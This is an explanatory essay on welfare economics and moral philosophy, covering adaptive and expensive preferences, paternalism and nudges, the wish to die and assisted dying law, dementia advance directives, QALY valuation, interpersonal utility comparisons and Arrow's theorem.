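In an essay in the collection by Sen and Williams, Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it forms in response to what a person can or cannot have, through a process that the person does not notice or control. His example is the fox from the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing when we keep the grapes from him. But he dislikes them only because he cannot have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for keeping them away.

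People can also adjust their preferences deliberately, and Elster does not object to that. Someone who knows that she will never be a concert pianist may train herself to enjoy accompanying a choir. He does not object to learning either. Suppose a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city, moves anyway, and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, his new preference should carry more weight than the old one. If sending him back would restore his liking for the farm, he has probably adapted to each place in turn. Another of Elster's tests is whether giving up on grapes changes how the fox ranks raspberries and strawberries. The fox has no good reason to reverse that ranking, so a reversal suggests that his preferences are not autonomous.

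Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Some illustrative numbers show the problem.

| Average utility, judged by | Village life | Factory town | Richer factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wants people have in the village | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| The wants people have in the factory town | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In Elster's example, villagers like the life they have. After industrialisation they would hate to go back, but they now want more than the town gives them, and their utility falls from 10 to 6. Someone who knows only how people rank the two lives can't recommend either, because people prefer whichever one they have. Someone who adds utilities must prefer the village. Elster finds this unacceptable, because even the smallest loss of welfare would then outweigh any gain in autonomy. He thinks people who have stopped resigning themselves to their lot have gained something that utility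 doesn't measure.

Sen similarly notes that someone living under a harsh regime may not have the courage to want freedom. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no clean water but did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme reached them. Afterwards they were more dissatisfied, and demanded water and electricity from the local authorities. A measure of satisfied preferences could record the programme as a loss. Nussbaum prefers to judge such policies by a list of central capabilities, including health and education, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them.

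This filter is harder to apply than the examples suggest. Elster admits that he has no general criterion for autonomous wants, and almost all of our wants adjust to some extent to what we can get. A woman who went deaf as a child may be content partly because she has adapted, but it would be insulting to discount her contentment and insist that her life goes badly. Nussbaum can explain why the malnourished women are different, because hunger is bad for people whatever they think of it, but that explanation relies on an objective list. Someone who wants to rely only on preferences could say that the women changed their minds when they learned about nutrition, so their earlier contentment was an ordinary mistaken preference. That reply works only when the adaptation depends on ignorance, so it doesn't cover people who know exactly what they are missing and have stopped minding.

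### Expensive tastes

Some people adapt in the other direction and need a great deal to be satisfied. Suppose we have £100 to divide between Ada, who gets a point of utility from every pound, and Ben, who is miserable without fine wine and gets a point from every four pounds. A rule that equalises their utilities gives Ben £80 and Ada £20, so that each has 20 points, and leximin does the same. A utilitarian rule gives Ada everything, because that maximises the sum of their utilities. People with expensive tastes therefore get more resources under egalitarian rules and fewer under utilitarian ones.

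The usual complaint is that Ada shouldn't have to pay for Ben's habits. Rawls argues that people have some part in forming their tastes and can take responsibility for them. One could therefore count Ben's utility as what he would have had from the same money with ordinary tastes. This looks fair if Ben took up wine to impress people, but much less fair if a disorder makes ordinary food taste revolting to him. Vallentyne allows for a standard that treats a genetic sensitivity differently from one a person has deliberately developed. Dworkin argued that we should ask what a person could reasonably regret lacking, and, as Sen and Williams report, he thought this question already involves ideas of fairness. We would then need a theory of fair shares before we could measure Ben's utility, so we could not use utilities to decide which shares are fair.

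### Goodin's case for laundering

All of these filters apply to what goes into the social welfare function. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, contrasts them with rights, which block certain results after everyone's preferences have gone in. A right might stop the townspeople from excluding Ada, but Goodin thinks a public body already disrespects her if it weighs their contempt before overruling it. He therefore prefers to remove such preferences at the start, and argues that people's own preferences often provide grounds for doing so.

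A smoker may wish he had no craving, so ignoring the craving respects his own preference about which preferences to have. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt may have plans that depend on staying healthy, and those plans can count against the refusal. People who dislike each other's religions may do best if they all agree to stop meddling. Goodin argues that even a sadist's desires imply that society should acknowledge people's dignity, since humiliating a person satisfies him more than kicking a dog only because the person has a dignity that the dog lacks.

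The argument about the sadist fails because a sadist who needs his victims to have dignity still doesn't need anyone to protect them from him. The other arguments are better, although they rely on more than people's preferences. Goodin concedes in a note that if preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish to be rid of a craving has no special authority over a strong craving. He appeals to people's self-image and self-respect to supply that authority. He also concedes that a majority may never need the tolerance of a small, permanent minority. A bargain of mutual restraint gives such a majority no reason to hold back, so Goodin appeals to the moral principles its members have absorbed.

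Critics overstate their case when they say that every filter relies on a judgement about the good, which the preference theory was supposed to avoid. Ron's doctor needs only medical facts. Ignoring the townspeople's contempt requires a moral judgement about what Ada deserves, but this is compatible with holding that each person's preferences determine how well their life goes. The criticism is much stronger against discarding the grass-counter's hobby or the contentment of people who have knowingly adapted. Doing so changes the account of what is good for the person, and it is hard to see what could justify the change except a view about which lives are worth wanting.

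### Preferences that change over a life

Even preferences that pass every filter can conflict with the same person's preferences at another time. Brandt gives the example of a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If he has lost interest by the time he is fifty, hardly anyone would think the ride still does him good. Brandt also describes a sceptic who for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed but asks for one when he is dying.

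Harsanyi avoids the conflict by counting only present informed preferences, including present preferences about the future. The fifty-year-old who no longer wants to ride the roller coaster can skip it, and the dying man who now wants a priest can have one. The rule does less well when a decision has effects much later. If a twenty-year-old cares very little about being poor at seventy, her present preferences support saving almost nothing. Harsanyi could call this a mistake, but she may know all the facts and still care very little.

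If we also count a person's later preferences, we have to consider that our actions now may change them. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Zinke thinks changing the preference is sometimes right, and helping a friend get over a hopeless love seems to be such a case. But a government that counted only later preferences could satisfy them by training its citizens to want very little, and the citizens would not object afterwards.

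Counting every preference for as long as the person holds it gives the wrong answer about the priest, because forty years of scepticism would outweigh a few hours of fear or faith. Another rule counts each preference only for the time at which the person has it, so the man's deathbed wish for a priest prevails. This rule also favours cancelling the roller coaster ride and protects the seventy-year-old's interest in not being poor. But in Hare's example, where a dying father wants his friends to look after his children, the rule gives his wish no weight, because he is dead and has no preferences by the time they break their promise.

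## Paternalism and the wish to die

The filters in the previous section change what goes into a social welfare function, but they do not settle what anyone may do to the people whose preferences are filtered. In the earlier example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which will not help him. A health ministry measuring how well its patients fare could ignore his request, so that getting B adds nothing to his utility, or replace it with his informed preference, so that getting A adds a lot. Ron may never hear about either decision. But a doctor who gives him A against his will acts on Ron himself, and needs a justification that the ministry did not.

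Even if A is better for Ron, it doesn't follow that the doctor should make him take it. Ron taking A willingly and Ron taking A while two nurses hold him down are different outcomes, and a social welfare function can rank them far apart. Groll, in *Medicine and Well-Being*, discusses Horace Johnson, a man with diabetes who may die unless a surgeon removes his infected toe, and who refuses the operation. Even though it would be better for Johnson to choose the surgery, having it forced on him may not be better for him. Groll adds that a competent patient's refusal is more than evidence about what is good for him. Johnson would be baffled if his doctor thanked him for the refusal and promised to consider it when working out what was best for him, because he had made a decision and expected the doctor to follow it.

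### Mill, Feinberg and Harsanyi

Paternalism means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill rejected it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not sufficient warrant". Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that this is really two principles. One allows force to prevent harm to others, which almost everyone accepts. The other says that a person's own good never justifies force, and that is the one people dispute. (Gerald Dworkin is not the Ronald Dworkin who wanted to exclude external preferences.)

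*Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism* (Qizilbash, 2020) sets out Mill's exceptions, which cover children and people who are delirious or too agitated to think. Mill also thought a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Otherwise, the bystander should normally warn him and let him choose.

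The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory around cases like the bridge. Soft paternalism interferes with a harmful choice that is not voluntary enough, and hard paternalism interferes with one that is voluntary enough. Feinberg thought that only soft paternalism could justify a criminal law. (Economists often use "soft" differently, to mean interference without coercion.) In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson explains that a choice is less voluntary if the person makes it under threat, has a relevant fact wrong, reasons badly, hardly thinks about it, or is too upset to think clearly. Feinberg demanded more voluntariness when the harm was greater or impossible to undo. According to Arneson's earlier *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Feinberg also allowed the state to step in temporarily so that others could find out whether a choice was voluntary.

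Once a choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg treats the person as sovereign over her own life, much as a country is sovereign over its territory. This holds even if she later changes her mind about the choice. If young people know that older smokers usually regret starting, and still choose to smoke, their future regret gives a soft paternalist no reason to stop them.

Arneson makes two objections to this position. First, nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because the Mexican government has based its economic policy on a false theory. If people are sovereign in the way countries are, their ill-informed choices deserve protection too, and soft paternalism already violates their sovereignty. Second, Arneson would support a law that makes hikers wear bright red in the hunting season, even if every hiker knew the risk and had insurance and the hunters would feel no regret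 after an accident, because he thinks the hikers' deaths are reason enough.

The example shows that preventing harm can sometimes justify overriding a voluntary choice. But wearing red is a tiny burden on a hiker, and Arneson himself stresses that some interferences restrict a person's control over her life far more than others. Forcing a competent adult to go on living in a condition she cannot bear is close to the most severe interference there is, so one can oppose it and still support requiring hikers to wear red.

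Harsanyi distinguished positive paternalism, which uses force to stop people from harming themselves, from negative paternalism, which is refusing to help them do so. He thought he had no right to forcibly stop an alcoholic from drinking, but no duty to buy him another drink either. He accepted force only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. By this distinction, a doctor who declines to help a patient die practises negative paternalism. A state that punishes a doctor for helping goes further because it uses force, though against the doctor rather than the patient.

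### Choices, preferences and nudges

Mill thought that seizing the man at the bridge did not really infringe his liberty, since he had no wish to fall. Grill disagrees in *Respect for what?* He thinks we owe respect both to what people choose and to what they prefer, and more to preferences that are informed and coherent. Our choices belong to us even when they go wrong through no fault of ours. For example, someone who breaks a vase she could not have seen should still help pick up the pieces and sympathise with the owner. So the man at the bridge loses something when the bystander grabs him, though his safety easily outweighs that loss. If Grill is right, people who intervene for someone's good should use as little force as they can, even when intervening is plainly justified.

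The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend influencing choices without force. A cafeteria manager can put fruit at eye level and still sell cakes further along. An employer can enrol staff in a pension and let them opt out. The aim of these "nudges" is to make people better off as judged by themselves. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein places this view between coercive paternalists, who favour more bans and mandates, and antipaternalists, who would at most teach people to choose better. He also accepts some mandates, including seat belt laws.

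The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have the settled preferences this programme needs. If Ada takes whichever of cake or fruit comes first, it is unclear which choice the manager should treat as her own judgement. Sugden concludes that public policy should respect what people choose, whether or not it matches any coherent preference. Le Grand (2018), in *Future Imperfect*, reports a similar complaint, that such policies arbitrarily favour one set of a person's preferences over another. Sunstein answers that someone has to arrange the food somehow. That is true, so the manager cannot avoid influencing Ada, but it does not settle which influence she would endorse.

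Qizilbash notes that Sunstein and Thaler compare people's actual decisions with the ones they would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control. Nobody meets that standard, so it could justify interfering with almost any decision. Someone who counts only informed preferences can still object to such interference, because informed people may want to decide for themselves.

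Sugden was writing about markets and public policy, where Ada can still pick the fruit tomorrow. His answer is much harder to accept when a person's wish to die comes at night and is gone by the afternoon.

### The wish to die under each filter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the questions of whether suicide can be rational, whether it is morally permissible, and whether others may help. Whether the wish to die should count towards a person's utility is a further question. Someone could judge the wish informed and still refuse to help, or judge it mistaken and still think it wrong to stop the person by force.

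A theorist who counts actual preferences has to consider everything the person wants. Someone who wants to die because she is in pain usually wants the pain to stop, and may also want company or a night's sleep. Death may rank first only among the options she thinks she has. If so, she is much like Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine because he wanted to get well.

The informed-preference filter handles many such cases, because hopelessness is partly a prediction. A person who is certain that she will always feel this way may be wrong, and her doctors may have good evidence that treatment will help. But a patient with weeks to live and pain that nobody can relieve may have every fact right. Harsanyi would accept each terminally ill patient's considered judgement about whether to keep taking addictive painkillers. He mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because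 he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. By the same reasoning, another patient's considered judgement that more life would be worse than none is an informed preference.

A depressed person's wish to die may be spurious. Some people who have had several episodes say, when they are well, that the wish came from the illness, and ask their families to protect them from it next time. Overriding the wish then respects what they want, as with the hand-washer who rejects her compulsion. The filter gives much less guidance when a person has been ill for her whole adult life and no period of health shows what she would otherwise want.

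The Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025) explains why suicide prevention seems such a good case for paternalism. Suicide often deprives a person of a longer and better life, and there is reason to suspect that impulse, overwhelming present suffering or a mood disorder has impaired her judgement. These suspicions are often correct, but the reasoning behind them can become circular. An observer may decide that a wish to die is irrational, take the irrationality as a sign of illness, and then discount the wish because the person is ill.

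Harsanyi comes close to treating what someone wants as proof of bad judgement when he takes the pointlessness of counting grass as a sign of disturbance. That is reasonable as a rough guide to evidence. But if wanting to die were enough to prove bad judgement, nobody could have an informed wish to die, not even a patient with weeks to live. The filter on preferences would then rest on a view about the value of life rather than on the person's own preferences.

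An assessor can avoid the circle by using evidence that does not depend on the person's decision. This includes whether the person can describe her condition and say what treatment might do for her, whether she decides sensibly about other things, whether the wish appeared suddenly after a loss, and whether it has lasted through treatment. The psychiatrist who saw Horace Johnson found him eccentric but not mentally ill, and so judged him competent, although refusing surgery might kill him. Feinberg's higher standard for irreversible harm is not circular either. It requires more care because death cannot be undone, whatever the person's reasons for choosing it.

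Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires helps explain what is missing when someone no longer wants to live. Conditional desires, like the desire to scratch an itch, depend on being alive. Categorical desires give a person a reason to stay alive, as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up can. Suppose a patient wants less pain and a softer pillow, and her nurses provide both. If all her desires are conditional, satisfying them improves the life she has but gives her no reason to want more of it. A rule that simply added up satisfied desires would not reflect this, because it would score her life higher for every extra day she had these comforts.

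Someone who has no categorical desires may still lose something by dying. McMahan, who discusses Williams's distinction, argues that infants who die lose goods they do not yet want, and he extends the point to adults. Some people agree to have a child only to please their partner, and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they cared about before. Thinking harder beforehand might not have made them want a child. A depressed twenty-year-old who cares about nothing in her future may therefore have a great deal to lose. McMahan's argument is much weaker for someone with three weeks to live, because few such goods remain.

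### How long the wish lasts

Temporary interference is easier to defend if the wish to die is usually temporary. *Where Are They Now?* (Richard Seiden, 1978) followed up 515 people who had been restrained from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. An average of about 26 years later, roughly 94 per cent were alive or had died of natural causes. A search of death records can miss people who have moved away or changed their names, so the true share of suicides may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to overturn the finding that most did not go on to kill themselves.

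*Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves. In the typical study, 16 per cent harmed themselves again within a year and survived, and 2 per cent died by suicide. After more than nine years, around 7 per cent had died by suicide. Estimates of suicide in the first year varied a good deal. The figure was about 0.5 per cent in the typical British study and 1.8 per cent in the better-quality studies taken together. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) pooled a larger body of research and estimated that 1.6 per cent had died by suicide after one year and 3.9 per cent after five.

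The great majority of people who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide, but some remain at risk for a long time. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed people for 37 years after an attempt and found that some were still dying by suicide near the end of that period.

All of this research counts deaths and injuries, which are only indirect evidence about wishes. Many people who harm themselves do not want to die, and some survivors may go on wishing for death without acting on it. Researchers in Ireland asked more than 8,000 people aged 50 and over whether they had wished to be dead in the previous month. Briggs and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 3.5 per cent had, and that 72 per cent of those people no longer reported the wish two years later.

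For *Desire for Death in the Terminally Ill* (1995), the psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues interviewed 200 dying inpatients. Nearly 45 per cent had at some point wished that death would come soon, but only 17 patients, or 8.5 per cent, had a serious and persistent desire to die. Of the 17, 59 per cent had depression, compared with 8 per cent of the other patients. The researchers were able to interview six of the 17 again two weeks later, and the desire had weakened in four. For *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), the team asked 168 cancer patients to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Ratings usually changed by less than 10 points over twelve hours, but patients' largest twelve-hour changes averaged 33 points.

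Six patients are too few to show how often a dying person's wish passes. The link with depression is stronger evidence, but it does not establish that depression had distorted these patients' judgement. Assuming that it had would make the argument circular again. The swings in the later study are a good reason to ask patients more than once, on different days.

Waiting also burdens some people more than others. A two-week delay takes little from someone who may have forty years ahead of her, and it may save all of them. For someone who will die in three weeks, it could take up most of her remaining time. Much of the help that people can offer in a crisis involves no force. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can talk to someone at any hour by calling 988 in the United States, or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

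### States worse than dead

Health economists need to assign values to very bad states of health because some treatments prevent or shorten them. They usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and most illnesses fall in between. States that people judge worse than being dead get negative values.

For decades the UK took its health-state values from 1993 interviews in which about 3,000 members of the public imagined living in various states of health. The descriptions came from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, with three levels for each. Dolan (1997), in *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States*, used the answers to estimate a value for every combination of levels. The worst combination had a value of −0.594. The successor to this set of values,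 for a five-level version of the questionnaire, also has values below zero.

The 1993 interviewers valued a very bad health state by offering people a choice between dying at once and living for ten more years, the first part in the bad state and the rest in full health. Suppose someone finds the two options equally good when eight of the years are bad and two are healthy. The two healthy years, worth 1 each, exactly offset the eight bad ones, so each bad year is worth −0.25. Someone who needs nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three bad months values the state at −39. A few such answers would outweigh everyone else's, so the analysts compressed negative values to stop at −1, which turns −0.25 into −0.2. This is a choice of scale, like the choice of Ben's unit, and it makes a bad year count for less against a good one than the person's own answer implied.

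Suppose two patients each face three months in a state valued at −0.2. The first will then recover and live twenty years at 0.7, while the second will die when the three months end.

| | Three bad months | Later years | Total QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.25 × −0.2 = −0.05 | 20 × 0.7 = 14 | 13.95 |
| Second patient | 0.25 × −0.2 = −0.05 | None | −0.05 |
| Either patient, dying at the start | None | None | 0 |

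The first patient would lose 13.95 QALYs by dying at the start. The second would avoid a loss of 0.05, or about eighteen days of full health. The patients may feel the same today and express the same wish, so their present state alone is a poor guide to what each would lose by dying. If the first patient's recovery were uncertain, one chance in 280 would be enough to outweigh the bad months. If the bad period lasted five years, it would count for −1 QALY, and the chance of recovery would have to be above about 7 per cent.

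The second patient's total also depends on the care available. If good palliative care raised those three months from −0.2 to 0.3, they would be worth 0.075, and living through them would be better than dying at the start.

These figures come from members of the public imagining states that most of them had never been in, and people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do. A negative value is therefore weak evidence that a particular patient would rather be dead, and it does not make it permissible to end a life. The figures can also conflict with what a patient wants. If the first patient understood her prospects and still preferred to die, a theorist who counts informed preferences would have to rank death higher for her, whatever the QALY total. McMahan could say that by dying she would lose twenty years of goods she does not yet care about.

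### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers who write assisted dying laws have to distinguish between cases like these without knowing how anyone's life would have gone. Oregon, the Netherlands and Canada use different criteria.

| | Must death be near? | Mental illness as the only condition | Request made before losing capacity to dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Yes, within six months | Not eligible | Not accepted |
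| Netherlands | No | Can be eligible | Accepted under conditions |
| Canada | No | Not eligible | Accepted in Quebec |

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, covers adults who can make their own medical decisions and whom doctors expect to die within six months. If a doctor suspects that a psychological disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, the patient must see a specialist first. A diagnosis of depression does not exclude her unless the depression impairs her judgement. She normally has to ask twice, at least fifteen days apart, but doctors can waive the wait if she is likely to die before it ends. The six-month limit excludes people like the first patient in the table, but it also excludes anyone who faces many years of suffering.

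The Dutch law of 2002 has no such limit. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that there is no reasonable alternative. A second, independent doctor must also see the patient. The patient's own experience largely determines whether her suffering is unbearable, but she and the doctor must conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative, so the doctor can refuse when a promising treatment remains untried.

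Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 and in 2021 extended it to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. Their assessment must take at least ninety days. They must learn about and seriously consider the available ways to relieve their suffering, but they can refuse any they find unacceptable. Parliament has repeatedly postponed eligibility for people whose only condition is a mental illness. The latest postponement, made in 2024, lasts until March 2027.

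In 2025 the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities urged Canada to repeal the 2021 extension. Critics of the extension fear that some disabled people ask to die because they cannot get housing or care at home. Such a request could be fully informed, since the person may be right about what is available. It still resembles an adaptive preference, and other people could supply the missing options. Supporters reply that refusing the request leaves the person without the care, with the same suffering and one option fewer. Both points seem right to me only if we separate the individual's request from the government's policy, since a government can owe her the care and still have no good reason to overrule her.

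### Advance directives in dementia

People sometimes try to settle these questions in advance by writing instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes Rupina, who wrote that if she developed Alzheimer's disease she should get no treatment for any life-threatening condition. She knew that some people with dementia are happy, but she did not want her life to end with a demented phase. She now has dementia, enjoys most of her days, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. If she catches pneumonia, antibiotics will probably cure her.

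Ronald Dworkin argued that in such a case it is best for the patient to die. He distinguished experiential interests, which are in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which reflect a person's judgement about what makes her life good. He thought critical interests mattered more, and that people at Rupina's stage no longer formed new critical interests but their earlier ones still counted. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied that many people with dementia still value things, rather than merely enjoying them. In a later book, McMahan reached the same conclusion as Dworkin.

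Hawkins thinks antibiotics are best for Rupina. A competent adult can choose something carefully, get it, and find that she is no better off by her own standards, so the fact that Rupina wrote her directive carefully does not prove that following it is good for her now. Hawkins also denies that an act benefits someone just because it improves the shape of her life as a whole. Rupina's case differs from that of the dying father whose friends neglect his children, because he never learns what they did, while she would know that she was ill, that nobody was treating her, and that she might die.

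But even if Hawkins is right about what is good for Rupina, her carers may have to follow the directive, and Hawkins takes no position on whether they must. Groll describes the usual order for people who decide on behalf of a patient. They follow her advance directive if there is one, otherwise try to choose what she would have chosen, and turn to her best interests only when they cannot tell. A directive comes first because it is supposed to carry the authority of a decision, like Horace Johnson's refusal. Feinberg's view also supports following the directive, since he let people bind their future selves. But Johnson can still change his mind, while Rupina can no longer revoke her decision even though she still fears its consequences.

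Carers who always gave priority to her present wishes would spare her that fear, but they would also make directives useless to anyone who, like Rupina, wrote one because she expected dementia to change what she wanted.

Dutch law allows a doctor to end the life of a patient with advanced dementia on the basis of an earlier written request. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2020, but the patient must still meet the other conditions, including unbearable suffering, and the doctor must watch for behaviour suggesting that the request no longer fits the patient's condition. Rupina is content, so she would not qualify. Different rules apply to refusing antibiotics. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment binding if it is written, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. The refusal stops being valid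 if the person has since done anything clearly inconsistent with it, and a court might have to decide whether telling her carers that she is afraid to die is enough.

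## What each rule needs to know about people's utilities

Suppose Ada and Ben both count, and someone has decided which of their preferences to use. Ada's utilities for options A, B and C are still 10, 4 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 3 and 4. The unit of the scale is arbitrary. Economists have a test that separates the information in such numbers from the effects of the scale.

The test starts from a list of permitted rescalings, which are those that preserve all the real information. If Ben's numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and nothing ties his scale to Ada's, anyone may multiply his numbers by a positive constant and add another constant. A statement about utilities is meaningful only if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true. "Ben's step from A to B is three times his step from B to C" passes, because multiplying his numbers by ten turns steps of 3 and 1 into 30 and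 10. "In B, Ada is better off than Ben" fails, because her 4 is higher than his 3 but lower than the 30 he has after the same rescaling. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, applies the same standard to rules, as Adler does, and requires that a permitted rescaling not change the ranking.

The test doesn't determine which rescalings to permit. Someone who thinks Ada really is better off than Ben in B will refuse to multiply his numbers without multiplying hers. List doubts that evidence alone could settle such a disagreement, but we can still work out what information about utilities each rule would need.

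Write Uᵢ(x) for person i's utility in option x. A level comparison states that one person in one option is at least as well off as another person in some option:

Uᵢ(x) ≥ Uⱼ(y)

A unit comparison states how large one person's gain or loss is relative to another's:

(Uᵢ(x₁) − Uᵢ(y₁)) / (Uⱼ(x₂) − Uⱼ(y₂)) = λ

Moving from B to A raises Ada's utility by 6 and lowers Ben's by 3, so λ is −2, meaning Ada gains twice what Ben loses. A zero comparison classifies Uᵢ(x) as above, at or below zero, a dividing line that means the same for everyone, such as a life barely worth living.

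We can make one kind of comparison without being able to make the others. We might be sure that a starving child is worse off than a banker without knowing how much more the child would gain from a blanket. We might also think a pinprick hurts two strangers equally without knowing which of them has the better life.

The table follows List's classification. A "stretch" is any change that keeps the numbers in the same order, and every *b* is positive.

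| What the numbers record | Permitted rescalings | Levels | Units | Zero | Rules that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | A separate stretch for each person | No | No | No | Pareto |
| Rankings and a common zero line | A separate stretch for each person that keeps zero fixed | No | No | Yes | Head count |
| Cardinal utility, no comparison | aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ | No | No | No | Pareto |
| A separate ratio scale for each person | bᵢUᵢ | No | No | Yes | Product |
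| Comparable levels | The same stretch for everyone | Yes | No | No | Maximin |
| Comparable units | aᵢ + bUᵢ | No | Yes | No | Sum |
| Comparable levels and units | a + bUᵢ | Yes | Yes | No | Sum, maximin |
| One ratio scale for everyone | bUᵢ | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of these, and the square-root rule |

### Matching rules to comparisons

The Pareto principle passes in every row, since no permitted rescaling changes a person's own order.

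Ranking options by the sum of people's utilities requires units that are comparable between people. If we multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive number *b* and add a different constant for each person, every option's total becomes *b* times the old total plus the same fixed amount, so their order stays the same. Using a different multiplier for each person can reverse that order.

Maximin is leximin without the tie-breaking, so it ranks options only by the utility of whoever is worst off in each. It needs only level comparisons to identify that person, because applying the same order-preserving change to everyone's utility leaves the same person at the bottom. If we take the square root of all six numbers, the lowest ones go from 0, 3 and 0 to 0, 1.7 and 0, and maximin still ranks B first. The sums go from 10, 7 and 4 to 3.2, 3.7 and 2, so B now has a higher sum than A. Someone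 who can compare only levels therefore has no reason to prefer the original sums to the new ones.

A less familiar rule multiplies people's utilities together. The mathematician John Nash proposed it for bargaining, where zero is each person's utility if the talks fail. The products for A, B and C are 0, 12 and 0. If Ben's numbers are multiplied by ten, the products become 0, 120 and 0. Changing a person's units never changes the order, because it multiplies every product by the same factor. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing Ada's gains with Ben's. It does require a fixed zero for each person and utilities that are never negative. If negative utilities were allowed, two people at −3 would score 9, while two people at 2 would score only 4.

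We can now see which option each rule puts first when we change only Ben's numbers.

| | Original numbers | Ben's numbers times 10 | Ben's numbers plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A |
| Maximin | B | B | A |
| Product | B | B | A |

If nothing connects Ben's scale to Ada's, both changes are permitted and all three rules fail the test. Maximin's ranking stays the same after the multiplication in this example because Ben's utility in A is 0. If it were 1, multiplying by ten would put A first.

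Prioritarian rules need even more information. The square-root rule ranked B first, but if 100 is added to everyone's numbers, the scores become 20.5, 20.3 and 20.2, and the rule ranks A first, even though every comparison of levels and units stays the same. Anyone who wants to give extra weight to the worse-off in this way therefore has to say where zero lies.

The rule that subtracts 2 for each person before adding requires even more information. With the original numbers, adding Cora to option B lowers the score. If we multiply everyone's utility by ten and still subtract 2 for each person, adding her raises the score from 66 to 74. So we need to know what quality of life the 2 stands for, in addition to fixing zero.

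At the other extreme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a head-count rule that needs only a common zero line. It prefers the option with fewer people below zero and lets one person, chosen in advance, break ties. This is too crude for most purposes, because lifting someone from −1 to 1 reduces the count but lifting someone from −100 to −2 does not. In Ada and Ben's case nobody is below zero, so the tie-breaker makes every decision.

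### Arrow's theorem

An election usually records only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow thought welfare economists should also use only rankings, because he saw no sense in adding a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora rank three new options, X, Y and Z.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cora | Z | X | Y |

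Ada and Cora prefer X to Y, Ada and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cora prefer Z to X. Majority voting therefore goes round in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
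- It always produces a social ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
- Nobody is a dictator, someone whose every strict preference becomes society's whatever the others want.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

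Arrow proved that when a finite group of two or more people faces at least three options, no method meets all five conditions.

One way to prove this starts with the set of all people, who by the Pareto condition always get their way when they agree. The proof then shows that some smaller part of the set must also always get its way when its members agree, and repeats this step until only one person remains.

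Suppose that Ada and Ben always get their way when they agree, and that the three people have the rankings in the table. Ada and Ben both prefer Y to Z, so Y must rank above Z. If Y also ranks above X, Ben has got his way against Ada and Cora. If it doesn't, X is at least level with Y and therefore above Z, so Ada has got her way against Ben and Cora.

Suppose it was Ben. By independence, Y must rank above X whenever he prefers it and the other two don't, wherever anyone places Z. Now suppose Ben ranks Y first, X second and Z third, while Ada and Cora both rank X first. Y ranks above X because Ben prefers it and the other two don't, and X ranks above Z because everyone prefers it. So Y ranks above Z, however Ada and Cora compare those two. Similar steps show that Ben's preference decides every other pair too, which makes him a dictator.

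The argument works because a ranking shows only which option each person prefers. A method based only on rankings can't let Ben win when he cares a great deal and lose when he hardly cares, because he ranks X and Y in the same order in both cases.

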